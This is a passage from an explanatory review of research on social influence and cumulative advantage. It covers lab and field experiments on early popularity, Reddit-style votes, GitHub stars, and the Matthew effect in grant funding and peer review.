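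Influence was also weak in psychology experiments. In Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, people said which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing actors all give the same obviously wrong answer. They agreed with the actors 37% of the time, but only 9% of the time when one other person had answered correctly. In a 2007 study by Goeree and colleagues, people guessed which of two urns a ball had come from, after seeing all the earlier guesses. This resembles Banerjee's restaurants, where rational people can follow a mistaken crowd forever. But when about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, only 77% of new guesses were wrong. People trusted their own evidence more than they should in theory, so their guesses gave later people better information.

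### Seven choices with a false start

A lead can shrink without disappearing. If the influence curve lies below the diagonal at 90% but above it at 60%, an option that starts at 90% will lose share for a while and then settle at a majority. The inversion experiment ended while the shares were still changing, so it couldn't rule this out.

van de Rijt therefore ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They made seven choices, each between two options, including pieces of modern art, song fragments, environmental proposals and film stars running for president. He deliberately picked closely matched pairs, and people choosing alone gave the worse option between 31% and 41% of the vote. For most of the other participants, he displayed a false starting count of roughly 110 to 10 in favour of the worse option.

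The better option won all seven contests. The first hundred people to see the false counts picked the worse option about half the time, and support for it then declined. Over the whole run of almost 3,500 people, the worse option's share of the choices was never more than five percentage points above its share among people choosing alone.

The size of the experiment mattered. Even if everyone had ignored the counts, an option with 40% support and a displayed lead of 110 to 10 would have stayed ahead until about 500 more people had chosen. If the experiment had stopped after 300 people, this delay could easily have looked like lock-in.

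In another version of the experiment, people could choose only between options they had "heard about", meaning those that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. When both predecessors had picked the same option, the computer recorded it again, so real people chose only when the two picks differed. The worse option won a majority of these real choices in two of the seven contests, where one candidate got 54% and one environmental proposal got 55%. van de Rijt counts both as lock-in, though with about 550 people per contest, only the 55% is clearly above half.

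Limited exposure protected the worse option in the other five contests as well. Suppose a fraction $c$ of people pick A when they can choose, and A's present share is $x$. A wins the next place if both predecessors picked it, or if they differed and the new person prefers it, so the influence curve is

$$f(x) = x^2 + 2x(1-x)c$$

At $c = 0.5$ this is the diagonal, and when $c$ is slightly below one half, it lies only slightly below the diagonal. For the modern art, $c$ was 35%, so A's false share of 93% would fall to 50% only after the total count had grown about four thousandfold. A better option may therefore not recover in practice if most people never come across it, even when nearly two-thirds of those who see both prefer it.

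### Experiments in which mistakes lasted

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, asked 2,271 Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of ten parallel worlds, participants learned which party had so far been more likely to agree. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more favourable in some worlds and Republicans in others. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed, compared with 0.18 for the gap in the two worlds where participants weren't told this.

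Neither party's opinion was "better" in this experiment, so the equivalent of lock-in is when the party naturally less inclined to agree with a statement ends up more inclined to agree with it. Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and found no sign that the worlds were converging.

Macy and colleagues designed their experiment to prevent the self-correction that van de Rijt describes. When people can see exact counts, each person who goes against the majority makes it look a little weaker to the next. They showed participants only which party was ahead, so a 51% majority looked the same as a 95% majority, and dissent had no visible effect until it reversed the lead. They argue that this is realistic, since people often know which party backs an idea but not by how much.

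In a second version, 2,310 people first had to explain their party's position and predict which party would agree more, for a chance to win $100. This seems to have shifted their attention from the crowd to the statement. Natural leanings then predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42).

Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, found lasting mistakes even when people could see the exact counts of earlier answers. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which painting was by van Gogh or how large an angle was. On the 25 laboratory questions that people usually got right alone, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases without social influence and 160 of 200 with it, according to the paper's appendix.

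Yet individuals answered more accurately when they could see earlier answers. In *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, Yang and Grenier use an example with three groups of three people to explain how individual accuracy can rise while fewer majorities are correct. Without influence, two people in each group are right, which gives six right answers and three correct majorities. With influence, everyone in two groups is right, but in the third group the person who is wrong answers first and persuades one of the others. This gives seven right answers but only two correct majorities.

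Frey and van de Rijt tested groups of up to 100 people online. Early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but according to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), an early wrong majority on a difficult question remained after 100 answers. A lasting early majority can also help. On questions that most people got wrong alone, showing people the counts of earlier answers raised the proportion of 100-person groups with a correct majority from 9% to 30%, because a few correct early answers could win over the rest.

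### The jump at a bare majority

Gelastopoulos and colleagues reconcile these results by looking at the middle of the influence curve, which jumps at 50% because some people follow whichever option is ahead, however small its lead. They call the size of this jump the marginal majority effect, $M$, and compare it with the quality gap, $d$, the difference between the two options' chances of being chosen when popularity favours neither.

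At an even split, people pick A with probability $(1-d)/2$. As soon as A is ahead, half of the jump is added to this, so its chance becomes

$$\frac{1-d+M}{2}$$

This is more than one half whenever $M$ is greater than $d$. The curve then enters the lock-in region just to the right of 50%. If people split 55 to 45 for B on quality alone, $d$ is 10 points. A jump of 14 points gives A a 52% chance of winning the next choice whenever it is ahead, so even a narrow majority can sustain itself. If larger leads have no extra effect, A's share settles at 52%. A mistake can therefore last without producing the extreme dominance of the superlinear urn.

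Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 questions from three experiments: van de Rijt's seven choices, the 20 statements of Macy and colleagues, and the 30 online quiz questions. They counted a question as locked in if A finished with a majority in at least one world. Lock-in occurred on 27 of the 28 questions where the jump exceeded the quality gap and on 5 of the 29 where it didn't.

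On this account, the quality gaps in van de Rijt's seven choices were too large for any of them to lock in. Five of the choices had jumps of 7 to 23 points, but the questions with large jumps also had large quality gaps. On the quiz, the jump was largest for geometry, smaller for art and smallest for visual puzzles, which suggests that people follow bare majorities mainly when they don't trust their own judgement.

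The rule is probably less precise than its record of 27 out of 28 suggests. Nineteen of the lock-ins came from the political statements, where participants saw only who was ahead, so the influence curve was a pure step and the rule was unlikely to fail. Close questions are also more likely to meet the definition of lock-in. If people split 55 to 45 and ignored one another, a group of 100 would still have a 13% chance of ending with a majority for the less popular answer, and at least one of ten such groups would do so about three times in four. Each quiz question had 10 to 15 groups of that size, so some of the apparent lock-ins may have been sampling luck.

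Yang and Grenier's test doesn't depend on a single unusual group. They took questions that 40 to 60% of people got right alone and looked at how the share of right answers varied between groups. If influence creates two stable outcomes, the groups should form two clusters. The groups formed two clusters in three experiments where people answered in turn, including both of Frey and van de Rijt's, but only one when people answered independently. Some of this pattern could arise without lock-in, because influence may push groups up on questions that most people get right and down on questions that most get wrong. In a fourth experiment, where people revised their answers simultaneously over two rounds, the groups formed only one cluster even with influence.

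### Why small gaps are the easiest to lock in

The smaller the quality gap, the less influence it takes to sustain a mistake. Frey and van de Rijt show this with a smooth influence curve that has no jump:

$$\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{s(2x-1)}$$

Here $q$ is the worse option's support among people choosing alone, and $s$ is the strength of influence. The table gives the size of the majority the worse option can settle at.

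| Worse option's natural support | $s = 2$ | $s = 2.5$ | $s = 3$ | $s = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | no lock-in | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| 40% | no lock-in | no lock-in | 81% | 96% |
| 30% | no lock-in | no lock-in | no lock-in | 93% |
| 20% | no lock-in | no lock-in | no lock-in | no lock-in |

With a smooth curve like this one, even the closest contest can lock in only if influence passes a threshold. The regressions for the 100-person groups imply an average $s$ of about 1.2 for the first fifty people and 1.9 for the second fifty. People therefore followed the majority more when it had more votes, which makes late corrections harder. But 1.9 is only roughly at the threshold, where lock-in is possible only for nearly even choices.

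A jump has no such threshold, because a jump of any size will exceed a small enough quality gap. In an otherwise even contest, a competitor with a 10% edge in fitness wins 52.4% of choices to its rival's 47.6%, a gap of less than five points. Eight of the 27 quiz questions with enough data had jumps of more than 15 points. If a 15-point jump were the only influence and the contest started level, the worse option would end up permanently ahead in about a third of histories, with around 55% of the choices. Once it led by 20 choices, it would have less than a 2% chance of ever losing that lead. A competitor with a 50% edge would win 60% of choices in an otherwise even contest, and a 15-point jump could not keep it behind.

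## Field experiments that hand out early success at random

Most of the experiments so far took place in markets that researchers had built for the purpose. Other researchers have used existing websites, where they chose some competitors at random and gave each an early success, such as a donation or a favourable vote. Because the choice is random, the recipients are on average no better than the rest. If they then do better by more than chance would explain, the early success must be the cause.

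Ordinary records can't show whether later success comes from early success or from skill. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the first quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 up-votes and the last quarter received 1.9. Early agents had more time to collect votes and fewer rivals, and early visibility may have brought them further votes. But the people running them may also have been more skilled.

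### Four websites

Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil published four such experiments in 2014. Healy (2014) describes the samples in *Success Breeds Success Up to a Point*. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the team chose new, unfunded projects and donated a small percentage of the funding goal to half of them. On Epinions, which paid reviewers according to how helpful readers found their reviews, they chose new reviews that they considered very helpful and gave that rating to a random subset. They also gave awards to some of Wikipedia's most productive editors and added signatures to petitions on Change.org.

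The table shows how often competitors had some later success. For reviews, this means a "very helpful" rating within two weeks. For the others, it means at least one more donation, award or signature. The percentages come from a University College London press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014).

| Website | Sample | Gift | Later success without gift | Later success with gift |
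|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 200 projects | a donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | 305 reviews | a "very helpful" rating | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | 521 editors | an award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | 200 petitions | 12 signatures | 52% | 66% |

Not counting the gifts, Kickstarter projects averaged 2.49 donations if they had received a gift and 1.11 if they had not. Reviews averaged 14.9 positive ratings with a gift and 11.4 without. Healy points out that all four sites try to recognise quality through their users' judgements, so arbitrary early success made a difference even in systems meant to reward merit.

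### Larger gifts add little

In a second Kickstarter experiment, the team varied the size of the gift. Some projects got nothing, some got 1% of their goal from one donor, and some got 4% from four donors. At least one other donor later gave to 32% of the projects with no gift, 74% of those with one and 87% of those with four. Projects with four gifts drew about 8.2 times as many later donations as those with none, but only 1.9 times as many as those with one. The difference between one gift and four was not statistically significant.

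If feedback were linear and depended only on the number of donations, four donations would bring four times as many later donations as one. A ratio of 1.9 implies a feedback strength of about 0.5, since $4^{0.5} = 2$. This estimate is rough, and the three extra donations may have had no effect.

The first donation mattered much more, multiplying later donations by about 4.3. The urn formula can't describe this step because it gives a competitor with nothing no chance of gaining anything, whereas about a third of the projects without gifts found donors. Perhaps the first donation reassures people that a stranger has taken the project seriously. *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success* (Yong, 2014) reports a similar pattern on Epinions, where four "very helpful" ratings did little more for a review than one.

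The petition result was the least certain of the four. Petitions given 12 extra signatures went on to gain an average of 2.32 more, compared with 1.74 for the others ($p = 0.079$). Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore wrote 400 similar petitions asking US states to reduce inequality through taxes (*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, 2016). Each started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers.

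The petitions attracted few signatures, and one person signed 321 of them. Excluding people who signed more than one, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 new ones, rising to 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 for the larger starting counts. The trend is statistically significant but tiny, since it took about 150 added signatures to produce one extra new one. Almost twelve times as many initial signatures brought only 1.7 times as many new ones, which implies a feedback strength of about 0.2. With repeat signers included, the trend is weaker relative to the total and no longer significant.

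### Up-votes and down-votes

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran a much larger experiment, published in 2013, on a news site similar to Reddit. It covered 101,281 comments over five months. They randomly assigned comments to start with an artificial up-vote, an artificial down-vote or neither. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to rate it favourably, and such comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. An artificial down-vote attracted more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to cancel them out.

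Unlike in the urn models, readers on this site amplified an early lead but corrected an early setback. Watts suggested to MIT News that the site's users might simply have been inclined to vote positively. The strength of the feedback also varied by topic. Up-votes attracted more up-votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

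An early up-vote could have worked by attracting more generous voters rather than by changing opinions. Taylor (2013), a *Science* paper on social influence bias, reports little evidence for this. The proportion of up-votes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

Readers don't correct down-votes everywhere. Collins's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment in which one up-vote raised a post's score four days later by 11%, while one down-vote lowered it by 5%. Votes on Reddit also affect where a post appears, so a down-voted post may move down the page before enough people have seen it to offset the down-vote. The same complication affected Music Lab's ranked column, and *Good Question!* (2026) raises it in reporting an experiment with random up-votes on the programming site Stack Overflow.

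### Popularity that does nothing, or deters

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) asked whether criminals could spread malicious software by making it look popular. They took 622 new packages of code for the programming language Python and chose 100 at random. Acquaintances gave all 100 packages "stars", the equivalent of likes on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Shen and Sood bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of them. This put the median package 19 stars ahead of the packages that were given none, or 69 ahead if it also had bought stars. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the median number of downloads from about 20 to 100.

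After three months, neither experiment had a detectable effect on downloads or on other developers' contributions. The experiments could have missed small effects. But developers have good reasons to ignore popularity: a bad package can break their own software, they can inspect the code, and many probably know that stars are for sale.

In the ordinary download records, packages with more early downloads also got more later. Shen and Sood put little weight on this pattern because adding downloads artificially had no such effect. The pattern probably arises because useful packages attract users both early and late.

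Visible success can even reduce later support. In *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns*, Morvinski, Lupoli and Amir (2022) found that people gave more to charity campaigns near their goal if few donors had contributed than if many had. The pattern appeared in records from a fundraising website, and two laboratory experiments with students showed that the number of donors could cause it. This was partly because people felt their own donation would achieve more when there were fewer other donors. In the urn formula, this would be a negative $\beta$.

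The size of early contributions can have a similar effect. *The Small Predicts Large Effect in Crowdfunding* combines crowdfunding records with five experiments and finds that people are less likely to back a new project if its early contributions are mostly large than if they are mostly small. A project that raises more money at the start through large contributions can therefore put off later supporters.

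### Gifts that change the recipient

Early success may also make people work harder. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, studied 200 highly productive Wikipedia editors who had never received a "barnstar", an award that editors give one another. They gave a barnstar to 100 of them. Over the next 90 days, 12 of the recipients got another barnstar, compared with 2 of the other editors. But the recipients' median productivity was also 60% higher.

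Restivo and van de Rijt attribute the later awards to prestige, because the 12 editors who got a second award hadn't been more productive than the other recipients before getting it. But effort could still be the cause. The first award could have encouraged all 100 recipients to work more, making each more likely to get another, with chance deciding which 12 did.

The award also seems to have kept editors from leaving. Only 5 of the 19 editors who stopped editing entirely had received it. The GitHub experiment shows a weaker sign of the same effect. In the first week or so, 3 of the 100 projects with extra stars disappeared from public view, compared with 37 of the other 522, but that difference could easily be chance. If early success does keep competitors going, it matters a great deal in contests where a better competitor has to survive a long period behind.

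### AI agents as the audience

The largest effect in the recent experiments comes from a simulated market. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) asked AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which of 114 economics papers they would read in full. The agents saw each paper's title and abstract, and how many earlier agents in their community had selected it. In an experiment with 200 agents in 20 communities, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five artificial selections at the start. Agents selected these papers 60% of the time, and papers without them 14% of the time.

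People might respond less strongly to early success than the agents did. The agents were all copies of one model, so there were no independent-minded readers with different tastes to offset the effect of the random early success. The agents could also select as many papers as they liked without having to read them.

Early leads that arose naturally mostly faded, even among these agents. In a separate experiment with 100 agents per community, a paper that was ten percentage points more popular than expected among the first ten agents was only about three points more popular among the next 90. The papers' overall ranking also nearly matched their ranking among agents who saw no counts, with a correlation of 0.95. Popularity therefore strongly affected individual choices but didn't much change which papers were the favourites.

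### How far the sublinear range extends

The experiments that compared gifts of different sizes suggest that feedback is sublinear, at least from one donation to four and from 5 signatures to 59. A lead can last under sublinear feedback, but it matters less as both competitors grow. This fits the 2014 experiments, in which recipients stayed ahead for as long as the team followed them.

But linear feedback can look sublinear when the counts are small. Suppose a petition also attracts signatures for reasons unrelated to its count, at the same rate as if it had 70 more signatures than it does. A petition with 59 signatures would then gain

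$$\frac{59 + 70}{5 + 70} \approx 1.7$$

times as many new ones as a petition with 5, exactly as observed. Among petitions with thousands of signatures, the extra 70 would hardly matter, and doubling the count would nearly double the rate of new signatures. The experiment can't exclude this, because its gifts stopped at 59. The crowdfunding results are harder to explain this way. The large effect of the first donation implies a constant of only about 0.3 donations, and four gifts should then have brought 3.3 times as many later donations as one, not 1.9.

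The gifts were also too small to trigger some of the strongest feedback. Change.org shows popular petitions on its home page, and GitHub has a page for trending projects, but neither experiment gave enough signatures or stars to reach those pages. Near such a threshold, a slightly larger count could bring far more attention, so feedback might be superlinear there even if it is weak elsewhere. On Reddit, one up-vote raised the average score by only 11% but made it 25% more likely that the score would exceed 2,000, which suggests that visibility amplifies some small leads much more than others.

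Short follow-up matters less for petitions than for other contests, because petitions get almost no signatures after two weeks. A Python package or a Wikipedia editor may stay active for years, so three or five months of follow-up can't show whether an early gap eventually grows or disappears. Donations to one Kickstarter project also don't show whether early success helped its creator fund the next one. Watts told Yong that all these systems are simple compared with careers and markets, where handing out early advantages at random would be impractical and unethical. In science, grant decisions can partly substitute for random assignment, because some applicants narrowly win funding while others who are almost as good narrowly miss it.

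## The Matthew effect in science

Merton took the name "Matthew effect" from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given". His evidence in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) was mostly testimony from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. This happened mainly with joint papers, where readers remember the name they already know, and with independent discoveries of the same thing, where the better-known scientist usually gets the credit. Merton trusted this testimony because the laureates had benefited from the effect and so had no grievance.

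Early in one physicist's career, famous colleagues got the credit for things he had also worked out. Later he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton called this a "rough-hewn justice", but it compensates only scientists who eventually become famous.

Prizes can create large differences in status from small differences in merit. The French Academy has only 40 seats and never gave one to Descartes, Pascal or Molière, whom Merton placed in an imaginary "41st chair". Most of the later research compares people who narrowly won an award with people who narrowly missed one.

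Merton didn't think eminence was mainly luck. By his count, the physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, and it took 30 other people to match what he had done alone. Merton also argued that the effect could help science even though it was unfair to individuals. A chemist at the time read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, so scientists used authors' reputations to decide what to read, and a good idea from an eminent scientist spread sooner. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he added it, the student wouldn't get enough credit.

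This defence depends on reputation being a good guide to the work. Merton knew of exceptions, such as Gregor Mendel's papers on heredity, which scientists ignored for years. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) find a problem even when prestige plays no part. In their 2,301 simulations, artificial scientists ran experiments, built theories and copied parts of one another's theories. When they preferred to copy theories that seemed successful, they discarded bad theories efficiently but explored fewer alternatives and overestimated their own theories more. When they adjusted their copying to maximise apparent success, their theories became less accurate, and inequality among them rose to levels like those in real science. Real scientists can check theories in ways these agents couldn't, but the simulations suggest that following success has a drawback that Merton's argument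 leaves out.

### Citations to papers already written

Merton's figures could not separate the effects of status from those of merit. For example, six universities produced 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the PhDs who later became Nobel laureates. Those universities may have given their students better resources and more recognition, or they may have attracted the best students.

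In *Matthew* (a 2012 working paper whose final version appeared in 2014), Azoulay, Stuart and Wang looked for a change in status that left the work itself unchanged. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, appoints a small number of scientists as its investigators, which is a great honour. Azoulay and colleagues paired papers that new investigators had written before their appointment with very similar papers by close contenders who weren't appointed. The two papers in each pair had almost the same citation trend until the appointment. The appointment brought money and prestige, but neither could improve a paper that already existed, so if the citations then diverged, the likely cause was that other scientists now saw the author differently.

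The older papers did gain extra citations, but the effect was small and short-lived. It looked much larger when Azoulay and colleagues controlled for differences between scientists but not between their papers. Studies that compare only scientists have therefore probably exaggerated the effect of status.

The boost was larger for papers that appeared in low-impact journals, covered novel areas or drew on several fields, and for scientists who had been less prominent before the appointment. Readers had less other evidence of quality in these cases, so it makes sense that they relied more on reputation.

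This boost was short-lived, which suggests that feedback in citations is weaker than in Price's model, although the later effects of such a small boost would be hard to detect. The study also compares only people who were near the top of their fields. Being unknown could harm a scientist's career much more than narrowly missing this appointment did.

### The same manuscript under different names

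Merton recounts that a committee of the British Association once rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh after his name had come off the manuscript. When the committee learned he was the author, it found merit in the paper after all. Merton adds that almost nothing was known about how often such things happened.

In 2022, Jürgen Huber and co-authors reported an experiment that produced the same situation on purpose. According to *Pandora's Box*, they asked 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and his former PhD student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. The invitation named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review the paper, compared with 28.5% for Inoua's name and 30.7% for no name. (These rates presumably leave out people who never replied, since the 821 who agreed are only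 a quarter of 3,300.)

People who agreed to review because they admired Smith might also have judged the paper more kindly, so the team took the reviewers who had accepted an invitation with no name on it and randomly gave each of them one of the three versions. Huber and co-authors report that 23% of reviewers who saw Smith's name recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

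This effect is much larger than the one on citations. Reviewers judge a new paper before anyone else has, whereas readers of a published paper can also see which journal accepted it and who has cited it. The contrast between the two names was also extreme, and the experiment used only one manuscript. Some reviewers may have inferred, perhaps reasonably, that a laureate's paper was more likely to be sound, but an unknown author with an equally good paper still loses out.

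*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* looks for a similar bias in ordinary reviewing, using 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences, some of which hide authors' names from reviewers. After adjusting for each conference's size, age and reputation, it finds that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its articles if reviewers could see the names. The conferences chose their own policies, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

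Bias at this stage could affect the rest of a career. For *Success in Science*, Kwiek and Roszka (2026) surveyed more than 10,000 scientists in Poland about what counts as success. Publishing in top international journals was the most central component of success, more closely connected to the others than grants or titles were.

### Just above and just below the funding line

The Dutch research council ranks recent PhDs who apply for its €250,000 "Veni" grant and funds everyone above a cut-off. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers, who were almost as good. Of these winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

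Part of the gap arose because fewer losers applied again. Only 40% of them applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Among those who applied, about 25% of the losers succeeded and 44% of the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, the gap of 16 percentage points would have shrunk by about 5 points if the additional applicants had succeeded at the losers' rate, or about 8 if they had succeeded at the winners' rate. So roughly a third to a half of the gap came from losers applying less often. Bol and colleagues found that the losers who didn't apply had mostly not left academia or moved abroad.

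Winners who applied again were also more successful, but apparently not because the first grant had improved their research record. Publications, citations and the h-index (a combined measure of the two) were no higher just above the funding line than just below it. The earlier grant itself may have impressed reviewers, and it may also have given winners time to write better proposals. The Dutch data can't distinguish between these explanations.

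Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near the funding line, 20% of winners and 18% of losers won a later grant. The gap is far smaller than the Dutch one, and there is about a 9% chance that the true difference is zero or favours the losers. The comparison is also less reliable because most of these programmes have no strict cut-off.

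Results varied widely between funders. At Luxembourg's national fund, 46% of narrow winners and 14% of narrow losers won a later grant. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the losers did better, by 50% to 38%, although that difference could easily be chance. The Luxembourg fund encourages its winners to apply again, while the Canadian one offers bridge grants to strong applicants who just miss. The size of the Matthew effect may therefore depend partly on what a funder does for applicants just above and below the cutoff.

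Traag and colleagues also modelled the whole pool of applicants, using review scores and citations to estimate each one's quality. An applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29% chance after losing. Past funding did not reliably raise review scores, so most of the effect came from who applied. The model may overstate the difference in reapplication rates, because Traag and colleagues could follow applicants only within a single funder and would have missed losers who applied to another.

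The latest such study has a weaker design but similar results for research funding. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 finalists in competitions run by the UK's Medical Research Council. They weighted the data so that winners and losers matched on age, past grants, publications and other measured characteristics. Winners brought in more research money afterwards but had no more publications or citations overall. Among women, however, winners received more citations than losers, possibly because the awards came with protected time and good maternity provision.

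The estimate for money is probably too high because Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 losers who had won an early-career award from another funder. These losers, about a tenth of all the losers at that stage, were the most likely to raise more money later.

### Whether a narrow loss can help

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found that some scientists who narrowly missed a grant later did better than those who narrowly won one. The study covered junior applicants for R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which average $1.3 million over five years. Between 1990 and 2005, 561 of these applicants narrowly won and 623 narrowly missed. Beforehand, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on all 11 characteristics that Wang and colleagues measured.

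Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the losers published as many papers as the winners over the next ten years, and their papers had more influence. In the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers and 13.3% of the winners' papers were "hits", meaning that they were in the top 5% of citations for their field and year.

Applicants counted as staying if they applied for or received another NIH grant. A year after the decision, the share who had stayed was about 11 percentage points lower among unsuccessful applicants than among successful ones. If the weakest unsuccessful applicants had left, the rest would look better as a group even if nobody had improved.

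To deal with this, Wang and colleagues excluded the winners who had produced the fewest hits from the most papers, until the same proportion of each group remained. This raised the hit rate of the remaining winners, but the losers' papers still had 17% higher odds of being hits. Wang and colleagues concluded that selective dropout couldn't explain the whole gap, and that failure seemed to have made those who persevered better scientists.

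This procedure is less conservative than it sounds. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 losers with the same range of ability. Seventy winners stay, for reasons unrelated to ability, but only the best 60 losers stay. About 28 of the remaining winners will come from the bottom 40% of their group. Removing the ten worst winners makes the groups equal in size, but still leaves 18 winners from the bottom 40% and no losers from theirs. The losers therefore look better on average, although losing has changed nobody's ability. Traag and colleagues use a simulation to make the same objection.

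Traag and colleagues' replication looked at applicants near the funding line who applied again five years later. The losers' papers from those five years had 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for the winners' papers. The difference disappeared when the replication included all applicants near the line, whether or not they applied again. Losing could still have helped some people if it harmed others equally, but selection in who applied again is a simpler explanation. A reviewer whose comments appear with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* notes that the losers' advantage seems to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

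The original interpretation has some support, because Wang and colleagues found that the losers who stayed had no better records before the decision than the winners who stayed. Selection would therefore have to depend on something they did not measure, or on how people's research went afterwards. The second is quite plausible, since a scientist whose work is going well has more reason to apply again.

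### How large the effect is, and whether it fades

Early grant winners do much better later than early losers, mostly because they were stronger applicants to begin with. Among all applicants in Traag and colleagues' data, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers won a later grant, a gap of 11 percentage points. Near the funding line, where the two groups are similar, the gap was only 2 or 3 points. If that estimate holds for other applicants, about a quarter of the winners' advantage comes from having won.

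The share was larger in the Netherlands. Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won a first grant raised about €180,000 more than those who narrowly missed one, not counting that grant. Bol and colleagues put the gap between the best and worst applicants at €450,000, so crossing the funding line accounts for 40% of it.

Status explains much less of the inequality in citations. Merton cites a finding that, in the five years before their prize, Nobel laureates' papers received 30 times as many citations as the average author's. The prize can't have caused that gap, though the status they already had may explain some of it. The boost that Azoulay and colleagues found after a major appointment is tiny by comparison.

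Whether an early advantage fades seems to depend on the kind of advantage. The citation boost soon disappeared. In the study by Wang and colleagues, narrow losers received $290,000 less NIH funding than narrow winners in the first five years, but no less in the next five. The Dutch funding gap, however, grew from €40,000 after four years to €180,000 after eight. Some of that growth probably came from the timing of the larger grants, which are for more senior researchers. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

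New readers keep judging published work, so they can correct earlier mistakes in how it was cited. A committee can't correct an earlier mistake if the person it rejected no longer applies, and a professorship can last for decades. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came to the cutoff, which would cost almost nothing and might persuade more of them to apply again.

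Money also seems to have only a weak effect on research output. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) examined researchers in three disciplines at Canadian universities. Those with more funding had somewhat more impact, but each additional dollar generally went with a smaller gain. In urn-model terms, feedback from money to output is sublinear, so researchers who keep winning grants won't necessarily far outperform their peers in research.

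Inequality in output does grow over careers, however. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a prestigious fellowship. Publication counts were more unequal among researchers further into their careers, but coauthor counts showed no comparable rise in inequality. The shape of the data also fits better with productive scientists attracting collaborators than with collaborators making scientists productive, although the study used only career totals, which don't show which came first.

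If each researcher published at a constant rate, relative inequality would not grow in this way. Cumulative advantage could cause the growth, but so could differences in skill that widen with experience. The funding studies give some reason to doubt that early grants are the main cause, since researchers who narrowly won one went on to publish about as much as those who narrowly missed out. An early grant seems to affect who gets later grants and senior posts much more than who produces the most, or the most cited, research.

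## Whether heavy-tailed sizes are evidence of cumulative advantage

Grant records follow the same people for years, but for most contests researchers have only a list of sizes at one date, such as firms' sales or websites' links. If the sizes follow a power law, researchers often conclude that cumulative advantage produced them. Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013), in *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks*, note that most network studies have only such a snapshot and treat its shape as evidence of preferential attachment.

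There is some basis for inferring cumulative advantage from heavy-tailed sizes. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, defenders of the inference argue that power laws appear in so many networks because preferential attachment arises naturally in so many settings. For example, a paper with more citations is easier to find and cite. Perc (2014) is more cautious in *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, saying that a power law is consistent with the Matthew effect but can also result from many other processes, whereas the absence of any heavy tail would refute the effect.

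Cumulative advantage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a heavy tail. Suppose a thousand equal competitors start a Pólya urn with one ball each, and nobody else enters. Feedback is linear, but only about one competitor in 23,000 ends up with more than ten times the average share. In Simon's model, where new competitors keep arriving, the proportion can be one in 160.

### Skill alone can give the same law

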